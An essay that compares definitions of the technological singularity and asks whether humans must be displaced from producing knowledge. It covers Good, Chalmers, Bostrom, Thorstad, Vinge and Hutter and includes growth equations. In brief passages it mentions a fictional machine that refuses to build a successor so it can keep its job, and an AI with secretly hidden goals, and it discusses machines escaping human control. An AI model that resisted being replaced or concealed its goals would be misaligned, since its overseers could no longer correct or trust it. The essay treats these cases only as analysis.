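# The technological singularity: competing definitions and whether humans must be displaced from producing knowledge

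## Where the term comes from and what a definition must settle

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), transforms human life. Writers disagree about what the turning point consists of. Some define it as a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, others as a limit on what people can foresee or control, and others as a phase of very fast technological change. The word "singularity" entered this discussion through a memorial that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society about his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

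That sentence is the only evidence. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's words elsewhere on the same page but not here, gave no date for the conversation, and did not say which of the two men chose the word. He had written the memorial in haste. On 30 December 1957 he sent a first draft, which already had the sentence, to J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. There is also little reason to rely on the remark as a forecast. Ulam remembered von Neumann's predictions about the Second World War as mostly right, but after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, and none did.

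The idea of a technological singularity predates the term. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, name the American historian Henry Adams as a forerunner whom most accounts overlook. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams measured progress by the power the world drew from coal, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He applied the same rate to steamships. A passenger in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. He expected an American of the year 2000 to "think in complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind".

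Adams later put dates on the process in a 1909 essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases of thought, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the final date would move only to about 2025.

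Adams's result depends on the unit of time. He gets seventeen years by taking the square root of 300 years. Three hundred years is also about 110,000 days, and the square root of that is 331 days. But Adams did see that an accelerating series can end in more than one way. Humanity might gain control of cosmic forces or enter "an indefinitely long stationary period". Machines do not replace people as thinkers in either case.

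The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966), arguing that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to that prospect and, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), called superhuman intellect its essence. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a long exponential trend ends in a fusion of human and artificial intelligence.

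It is not clear which field the term comes from. Amnon Eden, in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), suggests that it comes from black holes rather than mathematics. That fits Vinge's 1983 magazine piece, the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, which compares the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". It fits less well with the earlier conversation between Ulam and von Neumann, because "essential singularity" is a technical term in the mathematics of complex numbers. It means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, and so approaches no single one. Both men knew that meaning, though nothing in Ulam's text shows that they intended it.

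The phrase now has many senses. Sandberg lists nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. A definition must settle what counts as a technological singularity, whether one can occur while humans still produce knowledge, and how it differs from a natural singularity, a point at which the quantities in a physical theory become infinite or undefined, as at the Big Bang or inside a black hole.

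The displacement condition is a proposed answer to the question about knowledge. Under this condition, nothing counts as a technological singularity unless something has displaced humans from producing knowledge. Producing knowledge here means all the work of research, from choosing questions and forming ideas to testing, checking, understanding and passing on results. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) comes close to this proposal by treating AI's autonomous advancement of human knowledge as the most direct link between AI and the singularity, but it does not make that advancement a requirement.

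### Testing a definition

A requirement, which philosophers call a necessary condition, is something every instance must meet. A sufficient condition guarantees an instance. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, because widows are unmarried too. A complete definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so that it covers every case and nothing else.

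One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient. A critic can show that a condition isn't necessary by finding a genuine case of the thing being defined that lacks it, or that it isn't sufficient by finding something that meets it but plainly isn't a case. The counterexample can be imaginary, so critics can test definitions of the singularity even though there is no undisputed singularity to examine.

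*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) offers a definition that one can test in this way. Its necessary condition is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broadly human-level ability. Its sufficient conditions are that someone replicates the AGI and makes it visible. But Vinge allowed that biology might raise human intelligence beyond its natural limits. If that would be a singularity, AGI is not necessary for one. To test sufficiency, suppose a company builds a machine as able as an average office worker, copies it a few hundred times and shows it to the press, but each copy costs more to run than a person's salary. Human affairs would carry on much as before, even though the machine meets all three conditions.

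A counterexample works only if both sides agree about the case, and with the word "singularity" they often do not. Someone who insists on AGI can consistently reply that a world of biologically enhanced humans would be remarkable but would not be a singularity. But this reply excludes something that Vinge, who popularized the term, meant to include. Definitions of a disputed term are mostly judged by drawbacks of this kind, so it matters whose definition is being used.

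The displacement condition is meant to be necessary for a singularity, not sufficient, so a world in which machines have taken over research and nothing dramatic follows would not refute it. To refute it, a critic needs a case that deserves the name and in which humans still do the research. Adams's forecast is a candidate because thought accelerates beyond anything an earlier mind could follow, and all the thinkers are human. A defender would have to deny that this is a technological singularity or argue that such altered people no longer count as "humans" in the relevant sense. Displacement is also different from abandonment. Just before the singularity sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that "the present curiosities in science may cease". People who lost interest in science would stop producing knowledge without having been displaced.

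Defining the singularity doesn't settle whether it will happen, but a forecast can't be checked until its terms are defined. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh stipulates that intelligence is measurable and that the singularity is when this measure rises exponentially, then gives reasons to doubt that it will happen. Exponential growth in machine intelligence would be enough to meet his definition, but it would not meet Vinge's until machines surpassed humans. Two people could therefore agree about every event of the coming century and still disagree about whether a singularity had taken place. Sandberg complains that critics have also misunderstood the term, dismissing the whole idea as unphysical because they assumed it required something to become infinite.

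### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Whether anything becomes infinite depends on the kind of growth. Sandberg sets out the main possibilities with one equation for the growth of knowledge:

X' = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, or of whatever else is growing, and X' is how fast it grows. The constant g scales that speed, and the exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly the speed depends on the existing stock. Doubling the stock doubles the speed if φ = 1 and quadruples it if φ = 2.

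If g is 0.02 a year, X starts at 1 and φ = 1, then X = e^(0.02t) after t years. X grows exponentially at about 2% a year and is finite at every date. It doubles roughly every 35 years and reaches about 2.7 after 50 years.

If φ = 2, dividing both sides by X² and integrating gives 1 − 1/X = 0.02t, so X = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The first doubling takes 25 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 50 years, so X passes every finite value before year 50. This is hyperbolic growth, and year 50 is its finite-time singularity. After year 50 the formula gives negative values (−50 at year 51), which are meaningless for a stock of knowledge.

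Growth can also run into a ceiling, for instance because there are only so many useful facts to discover. The logistic equation adds a braking term for this:

X' = gX(1 − X/K)

K is the ceiling on X. While X is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches K, the bracket and the growth rate both fall towards zero. With the same g and starting value as before and a ceiling of 10, growth is fastest around year 110, when X reaches 5, and then slows as X approaches 10. Adams described this pattern without the equation when he wrote that the mind, if it behaved like a vegetable, "must reach its limits of growth".

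| Year | Exponential (φ = 1) | Hyperbolic (φ = 2) | Logistic (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.3 |
| 200 | 54.6 | no meaningful value | 8.6 |

At year 25 the exponential and logistic values differ by only about 6%, so an observer with slightly noisy data could not yet tell whether there was a ceiling.

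In this equation, any φ above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, but the date is very sensitive to φ. With φ = 1.1 instead of 2, it moves from year 50 to year 500. Some faster-than-exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example X' = X log X. Starting from any value above 1, X eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. A definition that relies only on faster-than-exponential growth should therefore not imply that growth becomes infinite in finite time.

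A hyperbola can fit real data for a long time and still fail. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how three researchers in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to one to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve became infinite on 13 November 2026, but Sandberg notes that population left the curve after about 1970. Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models expects a real infinity. They expect the equation to stop matching the world before it reaches infinity, perhaps after a very large rise.

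Walsh points out that the technological singularity is not a mathematical singularity, and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. But no date on an exponential curve is special. In the worked example, X grows by 2% in both the first year and the thousandth. Anyone who calls exponential progress a singularity and gives it a date must therefore base the turning point on something other than the shape of the curve, such as the moment when machines overtake people at some task.

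## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

Writers who follow I. J. Good place the singularity at the point when machines become better than people at designing intelligent machines. Each generation of machines can then build a better one, in a feedback loop that Good called an intelligence explosion.

Good reached the idea in stages. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described how it might start. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach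 it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

### Good's argument

Later writers mostly quote Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, which he finished in 1964 and they date to 1965 or 1966. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so by definition such a machine could design them better than any person. It could therefore design better machines, which could do the same, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

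Good does not say what the new machines would be better than. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that they would be better than the machine that designed them. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a better designer than people, such as that machine, could design something more intelligent than it. This assumes that something more intelligent is possible. At noughts and crosses, for example, a chess grandmaster is no better than a careful child, because both can already play perfectly. Good had considered such a ceiling in 1962 and thought it "odds on" that machines did not face one. If they did, the main hope of an explosive development in science would be "specially bred men and women". By explosive he meant far faster than in any science before, so in that case knowledge would grow at that speed with humans, though specially bred ones,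 still doing the research.

A machine able to design a better one might also choose not to. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job, and he replies that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit with new equipment. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answers that double the money needed for such a machine would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He gives no evidence for this, and his argument does not specify how long each round of design would take or how large each improvement would be.

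Good's "last invention" claim is that people would not need to invent anything more, though they might go on inventing for pleasure or because they did not trust the machines. Chalmers leaves out the condition that the machine be docile when he quotes the passage, but the claim fails without it, since people who could not control the machine would still need to invent a way to do so. Good's machine could take over the whole of knowledge production, and in 1962 he expected that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". But his definition covers only what the machine can do, so it does not include the displacement condition.

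### Speed explosions

A machine can also improve by thinking faster, without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster computers design still faster ones. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute, summarized it in a few lines in 1996.

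Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total time is

S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Everything after the first term adds up to half the whole series, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, because each one takes half the remaining time. After ten doublings, the machines run about a thousand times as fast as they did at the start, and less than a day and a half remains. After twenty, they run about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain.

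Physical limits would stop the series soon afterwards. The thirty-first doubling would have to take about 0.06 seconds, less time than light needs to travel halfway round the Earth. During the fifty-fifth, the machines would have to design new processors, manufacture them and start running on them in the time light takes to travel about a metre. Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out an endless series, and that finite energy would do so even in a universe without them. Practical limits come earlier. Ord notes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing hardware's capacity, has needed more and more labour and capital, and that factories can bring out new generations of chips only so fast.

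Ord calls the time for one trip round such a loop the generation time. He shows that, in general, growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and the gains add up without limit. Large gains cannot make up for slow trips, because if every trip takes at least a second, only finitely many fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

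Such a minimum rules out infinite intelligence but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. Chalmers imagines a combined process in which each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, his example figure, the forty-ninth generation reaches it. On Yudkowsky's timetable, that generation would take about a fifth of a microsecond to build. If no generation could take less than a week, all forty-nine would take about four years and nine months. Physical limits are therefore a much weaker objection to Good's definition than to one that requires infinite intelligence.

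Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article obsolete and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends or its date of 2021. The distinction between speed and intelligence still matters for the displacement condition. A team of average engineers running a million times faster would do more than a century of work in an hour. It could push people out of engineering research even if an average engineer could have had every one of its ideas.

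### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "singularity" only for an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion, and does not require anything to become infinite. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, he adds that the increase in intelligence must be rapid and must reach superintelligence.

His version of the argument uses three abbreviations. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Every step carries the proviso that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers calls anything that does so a defeater. With that proviso, the argument runs:

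1. Someone will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries.

Chalmers chose these time limits to be cautious. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce intelligence faster. Some philosophers deny that a copy of a brain would have a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system that acts superintelligently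 would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved, so using them would soon produce something more intelligent. Other methods, such as copying a brain, cannot be extended in this way. A more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original brain, although fast copies might help to find another method.

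Good's loop is the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers argues that if each system can create a significantly more intelligent successor, repetition eventually leads to superintelligence. This assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, with the gain continuing to halve. Those gains would never compound to more than about 21% above the starting point, so self-improvement could continue forever, with every machine more intelligent than its maker, without reaching superintelligence.

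Defeaters could include a nuclear war, a ban, a shortage of resources, or reluctance on the part of humans or machines. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because "there will be a singularity unless something prevents it" is nearly empty. A hard limit on intelligence would refute the argument, but a successful ban would not. He thinks that if a singularity does not happen, the most likely reasons are reluctance and active prevention.

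### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the loop as a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which appeared online that year and in print in 2025, examines it closely:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do.

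What happens after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. Let I be the system's intelligence, with I = 1 at the crossover. If people keep supplying one unit of effort and the system supplies I units, optimization power is 1 + I. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that a more intelligent system is easier to improve. The formula becomes

I' = kI(1 + I)

Bostrom supposes that human effort alone would double the system's capacity every 18 months, which makes k about 0.0385 a month. The solution is I/(1 + I) = ½e^(kt). The left-hand side is below 1 for every finite I, so intelligence becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches 1, at 18 months. It doubles in the first 7.5 months and passes a thousand times its starting level in the last day or so. Apart from rounding, Thorstad reports the same figures for Bostrom's model.

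Other assumptions about recalcitrance give very different results, even when growth starts at the same speed:

| Months after crossover | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance rises with I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 18 | infinite | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 36 | no meaningful value | 7.0 | 3.1 |

Constant recalcitrance leads to exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a straight line, even though the system does most of the work of improving itself throughout. A crossover is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. It also does not immediately displace people from AI research. When the system's intelligence has doubled, people still supply a third of the effort.

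### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. The hypothesis he criticizes is that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.

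Much of his case is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry greatly increased its research spending, while the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. This counts directly against Bostrom, who supported falling recalcitrance by supposing that roughly constant effort had produced a doubling every 18 months, about the pace of Moore's law. If effort was rising steeply, so was recalcitrance, and the right-hand column of the table is closer to the historical record than the left.

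A process is also limited by its slowest part. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole runs only ten times faster. Thorstad expects similar bottlenecks in mining, building factories and generating power. He expects physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

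The chess example is weaker than it looks because the same record can show linear or exponential progress, depending on the measure. Ord points out that a player's Elo rating is a logarithm of their underlying strength, which determines their odds of winning. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in those odds.

Thorstad argues, against Chalmers, that the proportionality thesis has almost no support. Chalmers's main evidence is that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design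 computers.

This criticism seems right, but it also limits what Thorstad's evidence can show. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular equation for growth. A past decline in research productivity is evidence about the future, but neither it nor Turing's success settles whether an explosion will occur.

### Replies to Thorstad

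Two replies argue that the hypothesis should still be taken seriously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend, though they also think the evidence makes strong growth plausible.

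The case for strong growth turns on software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all AI research, software progress alone could plausibly get faster and faster with no new hardware. This would avoid the delays of building chip factories. Ord sets out the model behind such arguments. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. Doubling A allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips, and with hardware constant, growth follows

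A' = cA^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers contribute after allowing for duplicated work, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic, whereas if β is larger, growth is slower than exponential. The equation already includes Thorstad's fishing-out effect, so to refute the argument he would have to show that diminishing returns outweigh the extra labour, not just that they exist.

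Nobody has measured the ratio λ/β well enough to decide whether growth would slow or explode. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini corrected an error in one estimate of the ratio, for software that solves linear programming problems. The corrected 90% interval, 0.82 to 2.42, allows for both outcomes. A critic in the same discussion doubted that doubling the computing power doubles the research. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining a machine that duplicates one talented researcher. The copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to hire weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a couple of copies would help, but said a company staffed entirely by them would become a "groupthink factory" because they would share all the researcher's blind spots.

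The need for experiments is a more serious difficulty. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the simple model treats thinking as the only input to progress. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software may not reduce that need by much. If so, the model overstates the case, and Thorstad's bottleneck also applies within the software loop. Ord adds that using more efficient software to run more copies of the same mind is an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion.

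### Which objections concern the definition

Thorstad's evidence about drugs, chips and bottlenecks bears on how likely an intelligence explosion is, not on what the term means. The same is true of Chalmers's defeaters and of estimates of λ and β.

But his dispute with Chalmers is partly about the definition. Thorstad says that exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. His example is intelligence that doubles every two years, which takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so the growth that Thorstad finds too slow would be fast enough for him. Defenders who move to the weak version also make the hypothesis easier to believe by claiming less, and someone could accept that version while agreeing with Thorstad that the strong one is improbable.

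An intelligence explosion is hard to define because the rate of growth depends on how intelligence is measured. Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that his argument would fail on some scales, and restricts it to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) tries to avoid the problem with a strong definition, on which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. It argues that infinite intelligence would pass any threshold. Its weak definition requires only that machines exceed human intelligence. The paper says that Good anticipated the strong definition, although his argument does not mention infinity.

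The strong definition still holds on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But Ord shows that the choice of measure can matter. If a system stops making mistakes, the average time it runs between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Such a system could be perfect at routine tasks and still be unable to do original research.

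A critic may also deny that intelligence is a single thing that could explode. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't depend on the concept of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps in building systems with more of that same ability, and a link between it and other abilities that people care about. Without that link, programming ability could explode and machines could take over the design of machines, while people went on doing chemistry and history. Someone who accepts the displacement condition would have to call this an intelligence explosion but not a technological singularity.

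## The singularity as the end of human foresight or control

Vernor Vinge was as interested in how an intelligence explosion would affect people's view of the future as in the change in machines itself. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, our ways of predicting what comes next will fail. Some definitions of the singularity are based on the idea of a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people living before it cannot foresee events, and others on the related idea that people will lose control.

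### Vinge's definition

Vinge first noticed in science fiction how hard the future would be to foresee. In a 1983 passage quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he expected people to create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought this prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his 1993 essay, he described "an opaque wall across the future". Writers had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to the unknowable.

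Vinge defines the singularity as the point at which people must discard their old models and "a new reality rules". He argues by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as different from humans as humans are from the lower animals. They might be computers, networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. Vinge said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

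Vinge calls both superhuman intellect and an "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, so it is less clear which one defines it. Either way, the failure of foresight is a result of the singularity rather than its definition. He adds that progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches". An unforeseeable future would therefore not be enough for Vinge, although it would satisfy a definition based on foresight alone.

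Vinge's definition does not require humans to be displaced from producing knowledge. He expected automation to take over higher and higher level jobs as the singularity approached, leaving truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", but he treated this as a symptom of the approaching singularity. He also thought the singularity could come from biologically enhancing human intelligence, which could leave enhanced humans doing the research.

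Vinge thought some of what lay beyond the wall could be foreseen. In the same essay, he predicts that superhuman minds will exchange information much faster than speech allows, and will copy and merge parts of themselves. The economist Robin Hanson pressed him on this point in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. In the debate that followed, Vinge restated his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Another participant, Hal Finney, argued in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) that even ants can predict some of what humans do. The restated claim is easier to defend, but it no longer defines a sharp point, because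 understanding can decline gradually.

The association between singularities and the failure of reason predates Vinge's article. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell discusses a 1975 essay by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. Pournelle and a fellow writer, Larry Niven, had heard Stephen Hawking lecture on black holes. Pournelle came away thinking that anything might emerge from an exposed singularity, and that the universe might not be knowable by reason. Niven said he could imagine people praying to one. Farrell thinks this anticipates the philosopher Nick Land, who wrote of a "technocapital singularity" in which markets and technology overwhelm human understanding. However, Pournelle was writing about physics, and Farrell does not claim that Vinge took the word from him.

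Vinge avoids describing the event in his own fiction. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) pass over the period in suspended time, and the book only implies that a singularity took place while they were away.

### Predicting a more intelligent agent

The usual argument for a prediction horizon concerns Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, gives the reasoning, which has four steps:

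1. Suppose that someone can predict, without a computer's help, where Deep Blue would move in any position.
2. That person could make the same moves in their own games.
3. They would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrow. A weak player may still predict many of the moves, for instance when only one is legal, and may also predict the result. *Vingean uncertainty*, a companion piece to the Arbital entry, describes how people become less confident of a program's exact actions and more confident of the final outcome as the program gets stronger. A beginner playing Deep Blue can be almost certain of losing without knowing how the game will go.

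That confidence depends on knowing the program's goal. Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. If they had secretly built it to lose in exactly forty moves, a spectator who assumed it was playing to win would have been confidently wrong, and its skill would have made the error worse. People who do not know a superhuman machine's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, but this tells them very little about the future. The chess example therefore shows that people can foresee some results of a superhuman machine's actions, but only when they know its goal.

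Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar distinction in December 2026. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that the order of the inventions he expects from the next AI models will probably be "very unpredictable, but the trend seems certain". A trend is much vaguer than checkmate, so it is harder to say what would prove him wrong.

Being hard to predict is also not a sign of superior intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system could surprise people by searching among possibilities they handle badly, even if it were less competent than they are overall.

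### What participants and outside observers would see

Whether foresight fails may depend on who is observing. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds with ever more computing power and compares what those minds would experience with what ordinary humans would see from outside.

The outsiders would soon find the society too fast to follow. They could record it and watch in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. If it ran a thousand times faster than they did, one day's recording would take nearly three years to watch. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to measure anything but coarse statistical properties. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. He also argues that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. This argument is weaker than the one from speed, because compressed information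 looks like noise only to someone without the program to decompress it, and the insiders could share that program.

If the minds inside and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power instead adds more minds, no individual gets faster. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, with insiders experiencing nothing unusual and outsiders seeing only noise. Outsiders could still understand the recordings by slowing them down if intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, but he thinks such a ceiling is unlikely.

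A definition based on human foresight therefore has to specify which humans' foresight counts. Hutter's insiders could include copies of human minds, which would keep up with events that baffled everyone outside. The outsiders would also play a smaller and smaller part in designing and building computers, but this is separate from losing the ability to follow events, since for a while they could be displaced from the design work and still follow it on a delayed recording.

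### Whether a prediction horizon is an event

A prediction horizon can exist even where nothing special happens. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* compares two slightly different paths of a ball bouncing between round disks. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each collision, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after twelve bounces. An atom is roughly a ten-billionth of a metre across, and multiplying that by five twelve times gives about 2.4 centimetres. A more intelligent observer could not predict any further, because the limit comes from uncertainty in the measurement.

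The twelfth bounce is no different from the eleventh. If the observer watches three bounces and then measures again, the horizon moves to the fifteenth. The ball never reaches the horizon because it stays twelve bounces ahead, and a singularity that behaved like this would never arrive.

Vinge's wall is supposed to stay at a fixed date while people approach it. Whether it would do so depends on the kind of growth. Suppose, for illustration, that people can foresee events only until technology is ten times as advanced as it is when they make the forecast. The earlier examples of exponential and hyperbolic growth, both starting at 2% a year, then give these horizons:

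| Year of the forecast | Horizon if growth is exponential | Horizon if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 115 | year 45 |
| 25 | year 140 | year 47.5 |
| 45 | year 160 | year 49.5 |

The horizon moves forward a year every year if growth is exponential, but barely moves if growth is hyperbolic, in which case people see less and less far ahead as year 50 approaches. One way to look for Vinge's wall is therefore to check whether careful forecasts cover a shorter period than they used to. Vinge's remarks about science-fiction writers are evidence of this kind, but they are one author's impressions of his colleagues.

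Altman (2025) describes the exponential case in *The Gentle Singularity*. He writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. He expects people to get used to each new wonder. If he is right, the limit of human foresight keeps moving ahead and nobody passes it.

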